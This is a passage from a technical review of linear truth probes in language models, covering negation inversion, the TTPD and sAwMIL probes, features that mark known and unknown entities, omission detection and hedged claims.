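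t_P behaves this way. In the early layers, results on negated statements can't show whether a probe reads the truth of the embedded claim, the probability of the text or the association between two names, because all three would produce inversion.

Something other than the probability of the sentence must be ordering the probe's scores in the later layers. The probe's ranking goes from backwards at layer 7 to correct at layer 16, although the training statements stay the same and the model assigns each text a single probability that does not vary by layer.

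Truth and probability may still be connected through training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones. In such data, working out whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next, and the model developed a truth direction. So a model may represent truth because this improves its predictions, even if the truth direction doesn't measure how probable the current sentence is. This would also explain why a model computes truth at a full stop, without being asked a question. It is unclear how much real text follows this pattern.

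### Could it be resemblance to the training text?

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's representation of truth depends on familiar wording. They altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, negating them, or rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Then they trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

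They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words of a text. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they confirmed that statements with high perplexity contain word sequences that are rare in that data. As perplexity rose, the probes got worse at separating true from false in every dataset they tested. On simple true-or-false statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 and then declined. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and it also appeared among the MMLU questions the model answered correctly.

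These results can't explain inversion. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text altered in the same way, so they measured how much information about truth was left in the activations. Losing that information pushes an AUROC towards 0.5, not towards 0. Negated city statements also show little sign of lost information, since probes trained on them classify them almost perfectly.

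A more plausible reason for middling results is that the test text differs from the text the probe was trained on, and this should matter more outside the standard datasets. Clinical notes, for example, are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments. A probe might do worse on "Pt c/o CP" than on "The patient complains of chest pain", although neither contains a denial.

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues raise the related concern that linear probes learn word patterns because activations mix many unrelated features. They propose following how activations change from layer to layer instead of reading one layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tried three versions of this idea on factual statements. AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.019 compared with the best single layer, so the idea helped little, at least on plain facts.

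### Is t_G a single feature?

In a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader asked whether t_G might itself be a mixture of features. Suppose the model has a feature that is positive for true English sentences and negative for true French ones. In English data, this feature looks exactly like truth, so a fitted t_G would include it. On French text, that part of t_G would reverse, just as t_P reverses on negated text.

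Bürger agreed that nobody can rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data, but pointed to the changes that had been tested. The researchers had fitted t_G to simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and it still worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, realistic conversations and sentences with other final punctuation. Each of these results makes one kind of hidden ingredient less likely but is not evidence against the others.

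Later studies suggest that models normally have a mixture of general and domain-specific truth directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, removed directions from activations to see which kinds of truth judgement depended on them. They found that some directions were used in all the domains they tested, some in only one, and some in a few. Domain-specific directions also changed the model's behaviour more effectively than general ones. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found multi-dimensional cones of directions that affect how models handle true and false propositions.

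*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) goes further and argues that factual correctness, the plausibility of a sentence's ending and suitable confidence lie along largely independent directions. Even within factual correctness, the directions for two sets of exam questions had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.31, and a cosine of 0.04 is almost a right angle. The probes did transfer between the two sets, so the directions had something in common, but it is hard to call them the same direction.

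*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured what a single direction misses by comparing it with a full linear probe. The direction was fitted to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations on pairs of affirmative sentences.

| Statements | AUROC, single axis | AUROC, full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
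| 250 pairs mixed from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Adding a second axis barely helped on the first two sets, so truth was close to one-dimensional when the statements shared one polarity and one kind of material. Mixing two kinds of material more than tripled the gap between one axis and two, presumably because a single axis had to fit statements whose truth directions differ.

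The study also argues that the gap grows when a model knows fewer of the facts, but its results for 14 models only partly support this. In IBM's Granite family, the model that could produce 34% of the facts had a slightly larger gap than the one that could produce 26%. Two versions of Gemma-2 with nearly equal knowledge had gaps of 0.007 and 0.098. The effect of mixed material, which the table reports for only one model, is much larger than the supposed effect of knowledge.

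Probe performance also depends on the type of task. Poulis and colleagues tested probes trained on plain statements at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well after the layer where t_G becomes dominant. These probes worked on negated statements and on statements joined by "and", but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on that task reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations did contain the answer, but not along the direction learned from plain statements.

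It therefore seems safest to treat t_G as whatever still separates true from false statements when the training data also varies in some other property. If the statements varied only in whether they contained "not", then only the reversals caused by "not" have been averaged out.

### Training on statements and their opposites

The most direct repair is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The contributions of t_P then cancel, and a mean-difference probe points along t_G. True statements therefore score a² whether they are affirmative or negated. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores of 0.48 and −0.28 both become 0.10.

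This repair weakens the result on plain statements, because the probe no longer benefits from t_P. In the earlier example, the gap shrinks from six standard deviations to about 2.7, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97 for both plain and negated statements. The result was similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where replacing the affirmative axis with t_G raised the AUROC on negated statements from 0.079 to 0.954.

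The proportion of negated statements matters. If their share is q, a mean-difference probe points along t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P, and true negated statements score

a² − (1 − 2q) b².

With the layer 7 values, this becomes positive only once q exceeds about 37%. In Levinstein and Herrmann's test on negated facts, the wider training set was about 3% negated. At that share, with the same values of a² and b², the score would be −0.26, hardly better than with no negated examples. Their model and type of probe were different, and a probe trained example by example can learn more from a few hard cases than an average does. Still, the small share of negated examples may partly explain why their extra training helped so little.

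The same cancellation should work for opposites without "not", such as "larger" and "smaller". It cannot remove a property that stays the same throughout the training set, however many statements the set contains. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that a greater variety of datasets improved results in every setting, while the number of examples mattered less. Adding new kinds of sentence to a training set will therefore probably help more than adding more sentences of the same kinds.

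### What TTPD adds

Bürger and colleagues turned their account into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, set out the steps in their version of it:

1. Collect activations for affirmative and negated statements, with labels for truth and for polarity.
2. Fit a truth direction by least squares.
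3. Fit a polarity direction with a logistic classifier that separates affirmative from negated statements.
4. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its positions along these two directions.
5. Train a final logistic classifier to predict truth from the two numbers.

Although much of the theory is about t_P, the second direction here is plain polarity. Using t_P would require first determining a statement's polarity and then flipping the sign for negated statements, because t_P helps with affirmative statements and hurts with negated ones. The final classifier can't do this because it can only add its two inputs together.

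Polarity can move the cut-off between true and false statements. Suppose that, along the truth direction, a true and a false affirmative statement score 3 and 1, and a true and a false negated statement score 0 and −2. Truth raises the score by 2 in both cases, but no single cut-off works, because the true negated statement scores below the false affirmative one. If the classifier adds 3 to the score of every negated statement, the scores become 3 and 1 for both kinds, and a cut-off of 2 separates true statements from false ones.

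TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, after reading some context, produces lies, defined as statements it knows to be false. Its accuracy there was 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. However, their conference slides give 93.8% for these scenarios, and the abstract on the conference website gives 82%. The accuracy on simple statements is 94% or 95% in every version of the results, and it is more relevant to negation.

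Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad were less impressed with TTPD, which transferred poorly from one subject to another. They tested several probes on 16 models, using affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The test was harsh because it also included statements about invented places and things, which the probes were supposed to label neither true nor false. TTPD learns only "true" and "false", so the researchers added a rule that let it abstain when it was unsure, but it still often confidently labeled these statements true or false. The overall scores therefore reflect how TTPD handles missing knowledge more than how it handles negation.

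TTPD did better on their other test. They took unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in", shifted the last activation along a probe's direction, and checked whether the probability of the correct ending changed more than that of a random ending. The standardized effect was 0.41 for TTPD, 0.16 for a mean-difference probe, and 0.44 for the best probe in the study. So TTPD's direction seems to affect the model's output, even if the classifier built on it does not transfer well.

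### Later layers, or a direct question

Reading a later layer takes no extra work and needs no negated training data, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it is enough to turn an inverted probe into a good one. But researchers can't tell from plain statements which layer is late enough. Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4, well before they could handle "not". A researcher needs negated statements to choose the layer, and might as well train on some of them.

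The last layers aren't necessarily the best either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that attention builds up the truth signal in the middle layers of small models, and that the MLPs start to counteract it after it peaks. The middle layers also look better when statements appear in context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without added context in four models, and found that the directions were roughly at right angles in the early layers and converged in the middle layers.

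The remaining repair is to prompt the model to judge the statement. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then read the activation at the end. For plain, negated and joined statements about cities, the resulting truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. The question also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to city statements without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

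Adding the question without "Answer:" at the end left the direction close to the original. A control prompt of the same length that began with nonsense ("Green table running bright") also shifted the direction, though less, and did not improve transfer in the same way. The improvement apparently requires the model to be about to output a verdict.

None of this shows that adding a question to the prompt fixes inversion. The gains that Poulis and colleagues report are mostly for arithmetic probes, at a layer where plain-trained probes could already handle "not". Laubrock's plain-trained probes are more relevant, because they inverted in two base models even though the prompt asked for a judgement. A probe trained without the question can also fail on activations produced with it, so the training and test prompts have to match.

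| Repair | What it requires | Evidence on negated statements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both polarities in training | Labelled negated statements, ideally about half of the total | AUROC rose from 0.079 to 0.954 in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cancels only what the training data varies |
| TTPD | The same, plus polarity labels | 94% accuracy on simple statements | Depends on recognizing polarity |
| A later layer | Negated statements for choosing the layer | Inversion at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, good transfer in the middle layers | May not work in smaller or base models |
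| A question about correctness | The same prompt in training and use | Inversion remained in two base models | Changes the truth direction |

It makes sense to train on both polarities first, since two of the other repairs also need negated statements. This combines well with probing a middle layer, where t_G is stronger and the probe loses less by not using t_P. TTPD is worth trying if negated statements as a group still score too high or too low.

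TTPD's dependence on polarity could become a problem in real text. Bürger and colleagues leave to future work the task of finding a reliable way to tell from the activations whether a model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither. This is easy for "Paris is not in Italy", but "The patient denies chest pain" is grammatically an affirmative statement about what the patient said. If the polarity direction responds only to "not", TTPD will apply the cut-off for affirmative statements to a clinical denial.

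## What does a probe say when the model or the text has no information?

An ordinary truth probe labels every claim true or false, even when the model has no information about it. The probabilities it assigns to true and false must add up to 1, so weak support for "The city of Bokaro is in India" counts as strong support for the denial, even if no one has denied the claim.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore define three cases. Let φ be a statement, ¬φ its denial and K what the model learned in training:

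- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ.

The thresholds ζ and ξ set how much support is enough for a statement to count as true or false for a model. Suppose both are 0.8. If a model gives 0.95 to "Paris is in France", the statement is true for that model. If it gives 0.5 to the statement about Bokaro and 0.5 to its denial, the statement is neither true nor false for that model.

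These definitions cover missing knowledge in the model, but they also work for a document if K stands for the document's contents. The table applies them to both models and documents.

| Information available | Claim | Enough support for the claim? | Enough support for the denial? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned where Paris is | Paris is in France | Yes | No | True |
| The model learned where Paris is | Paris is in Italy | No | Yes | False |
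| The model never learned where Bokaro is | Bokaro is in India | No | No | Neither |
| The note contains "No fever" | The patient has a fever | No | Yes | False |
| The note doesn't mention chest pain | The patient has chest pain | No | No | Neither |

If unknown claims scored near 0.5 on an ordinary probe, a researcher could use the middle of the scale as a third label, "neither", without building a new kind of probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this idea and also built a probe with three labels.

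### How sAwMIL works

Their probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It reads the activation at every token, because its designers doubt that the last token always carries the verdict. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can settle whether the statement is true. Training takes six steps:

1. Turn each statement into a "bag" of activations, one per token. For a classifier that detects true statements, the true statements are positive bags and all the others are negative bags. The labels don't show which tokens in a positive bag carry the signal.
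2. Fit a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. It tries to put every token from the negative bags on one side. For a positive bag, it sets a target only for the average score. If one token in ten scores +1 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.8, so that is the target for a ten-token bag.
3. Score all the tokens from positive bags and relabel the highest-scoring ones as positive, but only if they come from the part that settles the statement's truth, such as "Latvia". Relabel the rest as negative.
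4. Fit an ordinary SVM to the relabelled tokens.
5. Repeat the process for false statements and for neither statements, which gives three one-against-rest classifiers.
6. Rescale the three scores and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1.

The probe then uses conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible labels. It first measures how badly each label fits:

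misfit of a label = [1 − (its probability − the highest probability among the other labels)] / 2

If the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The method compares these with the misfits of the correct labels in a separate calibration set. Roughly, it keeps a label if more than 10% of the calibration statements fitted their correct labels at least as badly. The labels it keeps include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new statements come from the same source as the calibration statements, so calibrating on sentences about cities gives no such guarantee for clinical notes.

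If the probe's set of labels contains exactly one label, that label is the verdict. If the set is empty or has several labels, the probe abstains because it can't place the statement in any one group. A verdict of "neither" means instead that the activations resemble those for statements the model could not have learned.

### Where do unknown statements fall?

The 16 models that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested have about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and the three datasets contain 22,655 statements.

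Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to find out what a model never learned. The researchers therefore invented names for the "neither" statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names based on which letters tend to follow each other in real ones. The researchers then removed names that matched real places, drugs or words. Of 500 invented city names, 219 remained after checks against a geographical database and Google Search.

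The rule that let two-way probes abstain was also based on conformal prediction, and every abstention counted as "neither". In the base version of Llama-3-8B, a mean-difference probe separated true from false city statements well, but most statements about invented cities scored too far from the middle for it to abstain, so it labelled them true or false. The other two-way probes, including TTPD, often made the same mistake. Asking the models directly didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to overuse one answer.

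The next table shows how well sAwMIL sorted statements into the three groups. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing. They are averaged over the 16 models, using each model's best layer, and include statements on which the probe would have abstained.

| Training data | Tested on cities | Tested on drug indications | Tested on word definitions |
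|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Drug indications | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Word definitions | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

The comparison with two-way probes was uneven, because only the three-way probes were trained on "neither" statements. An ordinary three-way SVM that used only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on new statements from the same dataset, although it transferred less well to other subjects. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on a third label, and less from using every token.

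Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They measured this by effective rank, which is 1 for two directions on the same line and 2 for two directions at right angles. The average was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the three-way SVM. They conclude that models represent truth and falsehood as related concepts rather than two ends of one scale.

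One-against-rest training could produce this result even if truth and falsehood were symmetrical. Suppose the average activations for true, false and "neither" statements form an equilateral triangle, and each group has the same number of statements. The direction from the other two groups towards "true" is then 120 degrees from the matching direction for "false". The angle would be 180 degrees if the "neither" statements lay halfway between the other two groups. The result is therefore good evidence that "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false, which also explains why the middle of a two-way scale didn't identify them. It is weaker evidence that truth and falsehood need separate directions.

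### Does the model use these directions?

In the steering test on unfinished statements, the researchers record how the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random one changes after a forward shift along a probe's direction (Δ⁺) and after a backward shift (Δ⁻). The effect is

(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the correct ending) − (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ for the random ending).

Suppose a forward shift after "The city of Riga is in" raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and a backward shift lowers it by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the difference for a random ending is 0.3, the effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This subtraction removes any change that the shift causes to all words alike. The researchers then divide the effect by the spread that their statistical model leaves unexplained, to compare different language models and datasets.

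sAwMIL did best in this test, with a normalized effect of 0.439 for the strongest shifts, compared with 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe. TTPD came close without a third label, so the label itself may add little here. Because the normalized effect is an absolute value, it measures how strongly a shift affects correct endings in particular, but not whether shifting towards "true" makes them more likely. For sAwMIL, the researchers steered only along the direction for "true", so the test provides no evidence that models use the direction for "neither".

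### Is "neither" just a reaction to strange words?

Every "neither" statement in these datasets contains invented words, and none of the true or false statements do. A probe could therefore identify the "neither" statements by detecting unfamiliar words, without detecting whether the model has enough information to judge the claim. Good transfer between subjects doesn't rule this out, because "Staakess" and "candigemia" are both unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their use of invented statements to represent missing knowledge needs further checks.

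Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this question in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which compares invented names with names from well-known fiction. One of their fictional statements places Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean. They call such statements "neither" because the statements aren't true in the real world. This differs from using "neither" to mean that the model has no information, since a model may have learned a great deal about SpongeBob.

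Their method, P-StaT, changes which statements count as true and measures how many verdicts on real facts change. In the probe version, the researchers train sAwMIL to separate true statements from all others, then retrain it with one group of neither statements relabelled as true. In the prompt version, they put 100 statements from that group before a question about a real fact. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the probe or model accepts before the change but not after it. The table gives the median rates for the prompt version across 21 models.

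| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns from real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter patterns from fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Invented statements disrupted the models' answers more than fictional ones did. Spelling alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Dies and colleagues matched some of the invented names to the fictional ones by how often pairs of letters occur. But some retractions may be a response to the prompt. The models could answer "neither true nor false", which counted as a retraction, and a hundred sentences about nonexistent places might encourage that answer.

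The probe version had much lower retraction rates, below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for drug indications and 0.08 for word definitions. This is partly because relabelling leaves the model's activations unchanged and the real facts in the training data are still labelled true, so the new probe only has to classify an extra group of statements as true. The low rates therefore don't show that the model's internal representation of the facts is more stable than its answers.

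The study strengthens the objection by showing that familiarity matters. It doesn't settle the objection, because it didn't test whether a probe trained on invented names would also label familiar claims "neither" when the model has no basis for judging them.

### Features for known and unknown entities

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that models detect more than strange spelling. The researchers looked for features that respond to whether a model knows about a particular person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

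The researchers then compared the two groups at the last token of each name using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features. Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. The features that separated the groups most clearly were in the middle layers and did so for all four types of entity. The main "unknown" feature in the smaller model responded to a player called "Wilson Brown", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". These names consist of ordinary words, so the feature can't simply be detecting odd letter sequences.

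These features also affect behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse to answer almost every time, and could make it refuse even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature seems to work by reducing later heads' attention to the name, which makes it harder for those heads to retrieve facts about it. The shifts were large, about twice the length of the activation. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

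These features are evidence about missing knowledge only at the level of the entity. A model may recognize a basketball player without knowing what he ate this morning. "The patient has chest pain" contains no unfamiliar name, so an entity feature would not help detect that the patient's note doesn't mention chest pain.

Another feature, in the older Gemma 2B chat model, responds both when the model is likely to be wrong and when a text explicitly describes something as unknown. Ferrando and colleagues found it by comparing activations just before correct and incorrect answers, which it separated with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active in sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It might also respond to "patient does not know if she has a fever", the kind of sentence for which ConText has no label. But a note that never mentions fever has no such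 words for the feature to respond to.

### Do models notice what a text leaves out?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on a simple version of this problem. The models received an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on code changes.

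Insertions were much easier to find than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added unrelated lines instead of removing existing ones, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. They suggest that deletions are harder because a missing line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line", which raised the average score from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The improvement fits their explanation, but the marker would help any reader because it shows where the gap is.

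Newer results suggest that the easier parts of the test are nearly solved. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists two runs from May 2026 that scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code, one run scored only 44.7% and the other 23.4%. The page attributes both runs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may be a mistake, since the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse in the original test.

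Most real omissions are harder to find, because the reader has no complete copy for comparison. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. A second model, the "judge", checks each note against the transcript for errors. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

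The best of these designs caught 8.3% of omissions when it saw one note at a time, and it wrongly flagged 6.5% of complete notes. Rewording the instructions or asking several times didn't help much. It helped more to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one was in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms, and another caught 24.6% with 2.7%.

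Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in this kind of checking, but they released their benchmark and the judges' verdicts. All eight designs used an OpenAI GPT model without step-by-step reasoning. A Gemini model running one of the same designs caught about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%, so the weakness depends partly on the model and its settings. The weakness may not apply to people in the same way. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

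False alarms matter because a model that suggests additions to every list will appear to find omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models that reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at catching wrong entries than missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter model narrowed the gap, but it also proposed about five times as many unnecessary additions to correct lists. A frontier model looked more balanced still, but once its false-alarm rate was subtracted, its ability to detect omissions was indistinguishable from zero on one kind of list and below zero on the other.

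All three studies of omitted text test what models write, not their activations, so they can't show whether a probe could detect that a document leaves something out. But the method that helped in Fox and colleagues' study resembles adding "The patient has chest pain" to the end of a note and probing that claim. In both cases, someone must first decide which facts to look for, and the added claim gives the model words to process where the note has none.

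A probe for this purpose would need a "neither" label and training examples in which ordinary medical findings are missing from the note. Examples with invented names could teach it to detect strange words rather than missing information. Deleting a sentence isn't enough to make such examples. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

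## What do activations and probes make of hedged and attributed claims?

Unlike an omitted finding, a hedged one gives a model words to process. "The patient may have pneumonia" mentions the disease and shows that the writer isn't sure of it. Attribution has a similar effect, since "Ann says Paris is in Germany" contains a false claim that the writer isn't committed to. Before we can judge whether a probe scores such sentences correctly, we have to decide what the correct score is.

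### What is the right label for "Paris may be in Germany"?

The embedded claim is false and the writer's commitment to it is weak. Whether the whole sentence is true depends on what "may" means. On one common account, "may" means that some body of information doesn't rule the claim out. In the terms of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, where K is the available information and ξ is the threshold for calling a claim false, "φ may be true" is true if

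P(¬φ | K) < ξ.

This holds both for claims that K supports and for claims that K leaves open, so the answer depends on whether K stands for the writer's information or the model's.

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, decline to choose and call the truth value of such sentences unclear or undefined. They took false claims about climate change that three language models had correctly judged false, and reworded them in six ways, for example as possibilities, questions or reported beliefs. The models still answered "false" about 75% of the time, so they mostly seem to have judged the embedded claim. With phrases such as "It is believed that", they answered "false" only about half the time. That change is reasonable, because "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true. The study can't show whether hedges also affect verdicts on true claims, since it used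 only false ones. It also counted any response other than "false" as a change, even if the model just repeated the question.

The table gives the possible labels for five sentences with the same false claim.

| Sentence | Claim that Paris is in Germany | Writer's commitment to the claim | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Germany | False | Certain that it holds | False |
| Paris may be in Germany | False | Possible | Depends on whose information counts |
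| I don't think that Paris is in Germany | False | Usually understood as a mild denial | True if the writer is sincere |
| Ann says that Paris is in Germany | False | None | True if Ann says so |
| Ann knows that Paris is in Germany | False | Certain that it holds | False |

A single column of "true" and "false" labels can't represent all this, so a researcher who trains or tests a probe on hedged sentences has to choose one column and state which one they chose.

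### Measuring commitment on a scale from −3 to 3

Linguists study the writer's commitment as event factuality, the degree to which a text presents an event as having happened. Saurí and Pustejovsky's labels combine polarity with three levels of certainty. Later researchers turned such labels into numbers. *Neural models of factuality* (Rudinger, White and Van Durme, 2018) uses a scale from −3, for events that certainly didn't happen, to 3, for events that certainly did. Hedged events fall in between, and 0 is for events the text leaves open.

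Rudinger and colleagues also labelled more than 20,000 events of their own. Annotators answered whether the event had happened according to the author, then rated their confidence in this answer from 0 to 4. With c as the average confidence, the score is

factuality = ¾c if the event happened, and −¾c if it didn't.

A confidence of 2 that something happened therefore gives a score of 1.5. This score measures the annotator's doubt, whereas annotators for other datasets on the same scale judged how confident the source was or how likely the event was. A score of 1.5 can mean that the writer hedged or that the sentence was hard to understand.

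Averaging annotators' scores can also hide disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, describe a sentence that three annotators scored −3, 1.5 and 3. The average, 0.5, is nearly neutral, although none of the three read the sentence that way. Jiang and de Marneffe removed 250 sentences from one dataset because annotators disagreed about whether the score should be positive or negative.

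The scale has a sign for polarity, but "not" doesn't always reverse it. The effect depends on the verb that introduces the claim.

| Expression | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Know that something happened | It happened | It happened |
| Manage to do something | It happened | It didn't happen |
| Forget to do something | It didn't happen | It happened |
| Believe that something happened | Open | Open |

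Small changes in grammar can also change what a negated sentence implies. If Jo didn't remember to leave, Jo stayed, but if Jo didn't remember leaving, Jo left. Reversing a probe's score at every "not" would work for "manage" but fail for "know", because "Sam didn't know that Jo left" still implies that Jo left.

### "I don't think that ..."

According to the last row of the table, "I don't believe that Paris is in Germany" should leave the location of Paris open, because it only reports that the speaker lacks a belief. But in ordinary English, people use it to mean that they believe Paris is not in Germany. Linguists call this neg-raising. The "not" is attached to "believe" or "think", but listeners apply it to the claim.

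Jiang and de Marneffe trained BERT to predict factuality scores on seven datasets. One of them contains claims introduced by verbs such as "think" and "know" in sentences with negations, questions, conditions or words like "might". BERT's predictions on this dataset had a correlation of up to 0.89 with the human scores, but it had mostly learned which phrases go with which scores. Neg-raising sentences made up 58% of the negated examples, and nearly all of them had negative scores, so BERT predicted negative scores for sentences with similar wording.

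One speaker asked, "are you saying you don't think anything should be done in the short term?" The human score was 0, since a question doesn't commit the speaker, but BERT predicted −1.73. Another speaker described having been convinced that something would happen, then admitted being mistaken. People scored the event at −2, but BERT predicted 0.98, close to its usual score for events after "convinced". When BERT was trained only on four other datasets, its correlation on the claims with "think" and "know" was 0.59.

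BERT is a small model from 2018, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models. They are more useful as a warning about probes trained on those models. A probe could also score well on hedged sentences by learning that "I don't think" goes with false claims, and it would then fail on the same kinds of exceptions.

Reports of what people say were hard for a different reason. The trained linguists who labelled FactBank, a collection of news text, scored events introduced by "say" as neutral because people can report falsehoods, but untrained annotators often scored them as facts. BERT's predictions resembled the untrained annotators' scores, and such events accounted for 44% of its errors on FactBank. The right score for "Ann says that Paris is in Germany" therefore depends partly on whether it should reflect what the words commit the writer to or what most readers would conclude.

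### Has anyone tested truth probes on hedged sentences?

Very few studies have directly tested probes on hedged or attributed claims. The clearest is Fajardo's *An Inside Look Into How LLMs Fail to Express Complete Certainty*, a student project for a Stanford course. It used Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and statements, with activations from the open model Mistral 7B. Like them, Fajardo trained the classifier on plain statements about five topics and tested it on the sixth, but began each test statement with "I am X% certain that", where X was 0, 70, 90 or 100.

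Fajardo then trained new classifiers on statements with 24 other openings. Half of the openings affirmed the claim, and half rejected it, as in "If I had to guess, I would deny that". Fajardo reversed the labels for statements with rejecting openings. The table shows accuracy at layer 16, averaged over topics, as the percentage of classifier outputs that matched the truth of the embedded claim.

| Opening of the test statement | Trained on plain statements | Trained on statements with other openings |
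|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | Not tested |
| I am 0% certain that | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| I am 70% certain that | 54.1 | 55.4 |
| I am 90% certain that | 53.3 | 55.2 |
| I am 100% certain that | 54.8 | 54.9 |

The classifier trained on plain statements lost most of its accuracy with every opening phrase. "I am 100% certain that" is not a hedge, yet it lowered accuracy almost as much as the others. So the drop probably came from the unfamiliar sentence structure rather than from doubt. Schouten and colleagues similarly found that even random letters before a claim can change a probe's score.

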